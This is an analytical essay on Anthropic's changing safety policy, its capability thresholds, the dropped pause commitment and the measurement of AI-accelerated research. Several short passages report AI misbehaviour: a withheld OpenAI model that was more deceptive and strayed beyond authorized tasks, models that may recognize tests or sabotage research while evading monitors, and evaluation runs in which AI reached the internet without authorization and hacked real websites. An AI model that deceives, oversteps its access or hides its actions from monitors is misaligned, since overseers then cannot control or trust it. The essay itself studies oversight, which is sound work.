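In a log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had not fully followed the first version of its policy. One round of tests was three days late. More seriously, some tests left out basic techniques that improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Leaving them out can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and began tracking the gaps.

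By March 2025 it had stopped expecting dangerous abilities to arrive in groups, a conclusion similar to the one psychologists took decades to reach about Piaget's stages. It wrote that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and withdrew its promise to prepare tests one level ahead. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

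### Activating ASL-3 without a clear result

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, the first time it had used them. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had passed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but it had not established that the model had done so.

Anthropic later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity." Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a model that answers questions about viruses may still be little help to a beginner in a laboratory, so the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish.

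OpenAI faced the same problem two months later. It treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies acted because they couldn't show that their models were below the threshold. This rule is more cautious than waiting for proof, and probably more practical. It also means that a company with poor tests has to add safeguards sooner than one that can show its model is below the threshold.

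The precautions in these cases were affordable. Anthropic reports that it could put ASL-3 in place on its own and at reasonable cost. A company might be less cautious about an ambiguous result if the safeguard would halt its main product for a year.

Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard about a week before activating it. On May 14, 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model, from the attackers the standard must stop. It argued that the main danger at this threshold came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the filters than through theft. The argument is sensible, but given the timing, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had found a mistake in the standard or lowered it because it couldn't meet it in time.

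### Dropping the pause

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. But it said ruling out that ability was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

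*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the other changes. Earlier versions set out safeguards for two levels beyond current abilities, while version 3.0 covers only the next one. Anthropic also removed its statement that it would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people had understood that statement as a promise to pause.

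The promise always had an exception, which in 2023 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the commitment was binding.

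The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their models even against well-resourced attackers, including those backed by leading states. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search those logs for suspicious behavior by people or models.

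Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which require a model at the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer believes it is well ahead. If every competitor with a model at that threshold can already make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are as good. Neither promise applies if one competitor is careless and close behind. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may also pause at any other time, though it could do so without a policy.

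### Problems with the ladder and problems with competition

Some of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite concern the capability ladder itself. The company had found preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it expected, and its biology trials were too slow to resolve the ambiguity. It had also struggled to choose safeguards for models several generations away, and concluded that a fixed list of controls for future levels was too rigid.

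Another of its reasons was that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act by the time models reached the higher thresholds, but governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards were more than any single company could achieve alone. The RAND Corporation had reported that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

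These problems would have different solutions. If Anthropic were the only AI company, it could pause without falling behind, but it still wouldn't know whether its models had passed the biology threshold. With a perfect test, it would know exactly when to pause, but if it had several close competitors, it would still have a strong reason not to. The loss of the future tiers mostly reflects the weakness of the ladder, while the loss of the pause mostly reflects competition, so it would be unfair to blame stage models for both.

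The problems make each other worse. Anthropic had hoped to use a crossed threshold as evidence when it asked other companies and governments to act. An ambiguous result is weak evidence, which leaves a careful company more exposed to its competitors.

### GovAI's assessment and the incentive not to declare

A commitment to pause also gives a company a reason not to find that its model has crossed a threshold. Williams and Freund list this among the justifications for the rewrite. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have required very expensive safeguards or even a halt, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it, and its silence could have misled the public about the risk. Williams and Freund report no case in which Anthropic hid a crossing, and one would be hard to find, because a company can decide every ambiguous case in its own favor without anyone lying.

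Their first reaction to the rewrite was rather negative, and they still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that the company took the danger seriously. A report in which the company admits a high risk but defends the release won't have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

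They became more positive after looking more closely. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they think it's better to admit that than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep. They also point out that the change didn't weaken any existing safeguard. It added a public list of safety goals and regular *risk reports*, which cover some models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released.

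Williams and Freund's criticism of the new arrangements seems stronger than their criticism of the old promise. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress, and chooses what to redact. It must get a full outside review if a report covers a model at the automated-research threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also require an outside review, though the results may stay private. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum level of spending on its safety goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level, neither of which would depend on what competitors do. They also argue that if competition is the real problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

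### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated AI research more than any other. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, returned to a single one in February 2026, clarified it in April, and revised it again in July. Its policy page, updated on December 2, still listed the July version, 3.4, as current (Anthropic, 2026).

A company meets this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, or ninefold together, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

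The July revision clarified a case that the earlier text left ambiguous. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old pace, and AI doubles it. AI is then responsible for half of all progress, but the overall pace has not changed. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the pace might stay constant. It wants to detect the start of a process in which faster progress leads to still faster progress, and acknowledges that this "has proven difficult to operationalize."

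In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the documents for the company's stock market launch. On November 2 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9 it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. It based the November 10 announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The November 9 and November 10 statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

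Anthropic declared its most serious threshold crossed only after it had stopped promising to pause there, which fits the argument about incentives. But it may also have done so because companies have to warn investors about important risks, or because AI research had sped up by then. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation matters most.

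### What the commitments achieved

The clearest achievement is the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic planned in four layers. It would control who could use a less restricted model, filter requests and answers in real time, have other models review conversations afterward, and quickly fix any weakness that let users get around the filters. The company says it developed more accurate filters to comply with its own policy, which is plausible because the policy set a deadline and made the filters a condition of release. Anthropic might have built something similar anyway to protect its reputation, though probably later.

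A company can build a safeguard and still fail to apply it everywhere. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's second risk report, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters that it had not noticed at the time. Anthropic then revised its earlier assessment of the chemical and biological risk. An if-then commitment therefore needs tests of both the safeguard and the model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company has since built an internal system at least as good at defeating its biological and chemical filters as all the outsiders it pays to try. It had met this goal by October 2026, almost three months early.

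The risk reports also give outsiders much more to dispute than a bare statement that a model is at ASL-2 would. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues for its conclusion on misaligned AI through separate claims, and admits that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February edition didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

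Other companies soon followed Anthropic. OpenAI published its framework three months later and Google DeepMind within eight months, and by early 2026 Anthropic and 11 other companies had one. Governments deserve some of the credit, because they persuaded 16 companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But the Seoul promises follow Anthropic's pattern of thresholds and safeguards, and officials would have found it harder to ask for such a policy if no company had already written one.

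The idea then entered the law through California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, which all call for developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These rules mostly let developers choose their own thresholds. Vague thresholds may therefore be easier to comply with than precise ones, especially in California, where large developers must follow the framework they publish. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet such legal requirements.

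The commitments led to safeguards, imitation and law even though Anthropic had trouble telling when its models had crossed a threshold. They worked mainly by giving people a reason to prepare, and preparation can help even if no one can predict the timing.

### The delays of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 two companies held back models. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

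A capability threshold would not have produced this decision, because it concerns what a model can do, and OpenAI was worried about how this model behaved. A less capable model with the same faults could have failed the tests while a more capable one without those faults passed. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's case is less clear. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The release pause resembles an if-then commitment because Anthropic held models back until it had better filters against misuse.

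The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met, and the same concern probably motivated both. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as voluntary and as a demonstration of the principles Amodei wants in future legislation, including "speed limits" on AI that improves itself. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days.

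One test of how much the thresholds had to do with these delays is whether someone who had read the published policies could have predicted them. A reader who learned on November 10 that Anthropic had met its threshold would have expected better logs, more security research and more detailed risk reports. They would have expected a training delay as well only if they believed that Anthropic was clearly ahead of its competitors, or that all of its close competitors already had strong safeguards. Under the policy version that Anthropic replaced in February, they could have expected a halt whenever the required safeguards weren't ready.

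## Where thresholds fail when abilities are uneven

A capability threshold usually describes one ability or one job, but most jobs take several abilities, and AI models are good at some of them and poor at others. Suppose a small museum wants an AI system to turn a box of old letters into a printed guide. The system has to read the handwriting, translate the text, put the letters in order, write the guide and lay out the pages. It succeeds 95 percent of the time at four of these steps but only 10 percent of the time at reading the handwriting. If the guide needs all five steps and they succeed or fail independently, the system's chance of producing a usable guide is

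0.95⁴ × 0.10 ≈ 0.08

If the developer raises the score on the handwriting step to 80 percent, the chance of a usable guide rises from 8 to 65 percent, but the average across the five steps rises only from 78 to 92 percent. Even before that change, the average was a poor predictor, because a system that scored 78 percent on every step would have produced a usable guide 29 percent of the time.

The result also depends on who or what does the weak step:

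| Who or what reads the handwriting | Success at that step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| The system, in one attempt | 10% | 8% |
| The system, in up to ten attempts, with a volunteer who can recognize a correct reading | 65% | 53% |
| An improved system, in one attempt | 80% | 65% |
| A volunteer | 95% | 77% |
| Nobody, because the museum already has typed copies | Not needed | 81% |

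If the original system scores 8 percent working alone, the museum could reasonably conclude that it won't use AI for its guides any time soon. The result in any of the other four rows would show that this conclusion is wrong.

Automated AI research is a good case for studying this problem in safety thresholds because researchers have tested what models can do alone and estimated how much models speed up the people who use them.

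### Tests that leave out the hard step

A test that used only typed letters would give the museum's system a score of 81 percent, ten times its success rate on handwritten letters. A test on handwritten letters would be just as misleading for a museum that has typed copies. Tests of AI research can also overstate or understate a system's ability.

According to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, most benchmarks of research ability cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. The study instead gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but those papers' authors rejected both results. A benchmark that tested only engineering would not have revealed what the agents lacked.

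Epoch AI reported a similar failure in October 2026. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Neither model could have replaced the people who invented that method. But this was a single problem, and the models worked on it alone, so the result doesn't show how much they would have helped those people.

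Anthropic has its own test, CoBench, of whether a model could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model has to find the root cause of internal problems that staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85 percent. In the August 2026 risk report, Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent.

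By this measure all three were well short of the threshold. However, Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. If those had made up half of the original set, Mythos Preview would have scored about 77 percent on it. Removing easy problems makes it easier to tell strong models apart, but the score no longer shows what share of everyday problems a model can handle. CoBench could also make models look too capable, because finding out why an experiment failed is only part of research. A model that did it perfectly might still choose poor experiments.

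### Waiting for complete replacement

Suppose each of the five steps in making a guide takes the museum's staff 20 hours. If the system did four of them almost instantly and people still read the handwriting, a guide would take 20 hours instead of 100, and the same staff could produce five times as many. The system would still not meet a threshold for replacing the staff.

A company meets one part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research if its models could replace all of its researchers. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes an internal survey in which only one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. In August, Anthropic still believed that its models couldn't replace its researchers, especially the senior ones.

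Partial automation had gone much further. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the study that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. In it, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because of AI.

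The team was not unanimous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that METR's benchmark estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

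If overall progress did double, researchers must have sped up by much more than that. Cotra (2026) gives the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because companies use more computation and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If computation grows no faster than before, researchers have to contribute three units instead of one to double the total from two to four.

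Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labor and computation for experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labor, so tripling output takes nine times as much labor. Cotra is uncertain how large the speedup is and how much of it comes from AI, so her range is roughly four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

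With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the first two steps of this calculation give a labor speedup of only about threefold. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speedup at about twelvefold. All of these figures are uncertain, but even the lowest would mean that people work much faster, and this could happen without the condition for complete replacement being met. METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility.

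The other part of Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is better suited to partial automation. In its public August report, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speedup had already passed double. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one leading indicator in the private report.

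The difference between 1.97 and 2 may decide whether a company has crossed its threshold, but it barely changes the danger. METR thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the threshold, yet it agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Both judgments can be right because a doubling is only an early warning of the runaway progress that worries Anthropic most. Within a year, that progress could bring gains equivalent to multiplying computation by between a thousand and ten billion.

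### When people supply what the model lacks

METR's and Epoch AI's findings seem hard to reconcile. Models working alone recovered only a small part of a human invention, yet AI was apparently making progress much faster at a company full of researchers. The simplest explanation is that people supplied the ideas and the models did much of the work of testing them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more. (Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause of the speedup, so AI may not deserve all of the credit.)

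A test of the model alone can't measure this partnership. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, interactive AI agents were working six times as many hours as employees. The agents produced so much that human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so they started building tools to keep track of it.

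Another AI system can also take over part of the reviewing. Claude Opus 4.8 checks proposed code changes at Anthropic, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of these reviews. This makes the company faster, but a mistake that both models are prone to make may go unnoticed.

The same problem affects tests for misuse, where evaluators have to guess who will use the model. A weapons threshold that mentions people with basic training assumes a particular kind of user, but different users need different help. A skilled technician may be able to use advice that a beginner couldn't follow, and a beginner may need explanations of things the technician already knows. A trial with only one of these groups could miss the danger from the other.

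### Repairing the last weakness

Now suppose the museum's system has two weak steps, reading handwriting and translating, and succeeds at each only 10 percent of the time. It produces a usable guide less than 1 percent of the time. Improving one weak step to 80 percent raises that figure to only 7 percent, but then improving the other to 80 percent raises it to 55 percent. Someone who counted only usable guides would have seen little benefit from the first improvement and might expect little from the second.

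Model 2 is a real but less dramatic example of uneven improvement. It beat Mythos 5 by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress, but by 12.5 points on CoBench. Two more gains of that size would take a model past 85 percent on CoBench, yet anyone who used the index to decide when to retest would have seen no reason to hurry. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't try to give it broad general skills.

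Fixing one weakness also might not make research suddenly take off. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined how much researchers gain from faster coding when other work is the bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else speeds up, even instant coding can at most double their output. An experiment that now takes an afternoon to prepare may still require weeks of training. In the museum example, we assumed that handwriting was the only obstacle, but researchers often discover the next obstacle only after removing the last one.

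*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for such obstacles at Anthropic and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is important evidence because the METR team saw internal data that no other outsider has seen. But readers have to take it largely on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

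### Whether unevenness makes AI safer

A defender of current safety policies could answer that they already allow for unevenness. Companies set separate thresholds for different dangers, so nobody has to assume that a model good at biology is also good at AI research. They also set more than one threshold within some domains. R&D World reports that Anthropic considers Claude Fable 5.1 capable of lowering the barriers to chemical or biological weapons, which is the lower of its two thresholds for such weapons. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which FutureSearch cites, has separate entries for accelerating AI research and automating it, both marked as not reached.

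Setting a separate threshold for each domain handles unevenness between domains well, and is clearly better than giving each model a single level. But the museum's system was uneven within a single job, and a biology threshold has the same problem if a model knows the theory but can't help with laboratory work. Separate thresholds may also miss harm that requires abilities from several domains, such as breaking into a computer system and then persuading an employee to ignore the alarm.

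A second defense is that an uneven system needs people to do what it can't, so it is less able to cause harm on its own. Anthropic uses a version of this argument in its August report to claim that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities." In tests, they were poor at complicated reasoning without writing it down and at disguising their actions. A model that tried to sabotage the company's research would therefore probably reveal its plan to the systems that monitor it. If that's right, we should prefer a model that is excellent at programming but bad at hiding its actions to one that is excellent at both.

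I think this is the strongest reason to see unevenness as protective, but it depends on models remaining weak at covert action. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models did have strong covert abilities, many of its other claims would fail too. It also acknowledges that its tests might miss such abilities, which is hard to avoid when the ability is hiding things. The monitoring has to work as well. Mowshowitz points out that during one set of Anthropic's evaluations, AI had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only in a later review, which it began after problems at OpenAI.

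A model's reliance on a person to do part of a task also gives no protection against misuse. A thief who wants a model's help with a burglary will be willing to do the physical parts.

A threshold can still work if companies act early enough. Anthropic turned on its stronger biology safeguards in 2025 without proof that its model had crossed the threshold, so it didn't need to know exactly which abilities a beginner would lack. The main drawback of acting early is false alarms, which Anthropic has since reduced. R&D World reports that updated safeguards for Fable 5.1 interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology 85 percent less often. Acting early is much harder when the safeguard is to delay a model, because refining the safeguard can't shorten a six-month delay.

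### What each remedy would catch

The most obvious remedy is a safety margin. If a system becomes dangerous at 60 percent success, the company could promise to act at 30 percent. That would work for a system that improves steadily, but not for the museum's system, which passed both marks at once when a single upgrade took it from 8 to 65 percent. A margin based on the separate steps would do better. For example, the company could be required to act once the system is strong at all but one of them. But some systems may stay stuck on the last step for years, and the company would have to pay for precautions the whole time.

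To use such a rule, evaluators have to know the steps. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at listing them for AI research, rating over sixty tasks in six categories from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates each one. Evaluators could use a list like this to track AI's weakest and strongest abilities together, seeing which tasks still depend on people and when AI begins to automate the last of them in a category. A jaggedness index can't do this, because it condenses the whole pattern into one number. But Epoch AI says its list may have missed some tasks entirely. The ratings are also its researchers' own judgments, and a rise from 1 to 2 doesn't necessarily save as much work as a rise from 4 to 5.

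If a person supplies an ability the model lacks, neither a margin nor a list would catch this unless evaluators test people and models together. The standard method is to let some people use the model, or to allow it for some tasks, and compare the results with work done without it. This is getting harder. In February, METR (2026) described a study in which software developers chose which tasks to submit, knowing that METR might forbid AI for some of them. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the study will underestimate its benefit. METR suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, in which people might be more willing to follow the rules.

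Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper, but they may overestimate it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working about three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group it examined, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people misjudged AI's effect on their productivity.

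A company could watch for effects instead of guessing about abilities. If models are improving twice as fast as before and AI is the likely cause, it doesn't matter whether AI did the work alone or with people's help, or which weakness the developers fixed. A trigger of this kind detected the acceleration at Anthropic when complete replacement still looked some way off.

This remedy also detected the acceleration late. Anthropic's August report covered its models as of July 15, and METR published its doubts about them on November 5. At twice the old pace, a company would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in that time. Outsiders would probably have noticed even later on their own. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. METR's estimate rose from about 1.7 to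 1.9 when it included recent internal models. Waiting for an effect is also a poor plan when the effect would be catastrophic, so this remedy suits a gradual acceleration of research much better than it suits biological weapons.

Some companies now rely less on fixed levels and more on written arguments that the remaining risk is acceptable. A company can use such an argument to address unevenness directly, by explaining which step a model can't do, why that step is necessary and what would happen if someone else did it. Outsiders can then dispute each part. For example, in its review of the February report, METR objected that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because it was small and partly because people struggle to answer such questions accurately. But outsiders can only use the evidence they have, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated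 R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not made public.

An argument can also be wrong in ways its authors didn't think of. Anthropic's August report lists eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. Mowshowitz objects that we learn little about other dangers by ruling out eight that Anthropic chose in advance. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from very low to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, and revised its February rating in the same way.

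The larger problem is that a company can keep adjusting an argument as its models improve, without ever having to stop. Mowshowitz wants companies to honor their thresholds even when they think crossing a particular one is harmless, because otherwise they will find a reason to make an exception whenever a release is due. A company could meet this objection without going back to broad capability levels by naming the weaknesses its argument depends on and saying in advance what test result would make it withdraw the argument. For Anthropic, that might be a certain score on tests of reasoning that a model doesn't write down.
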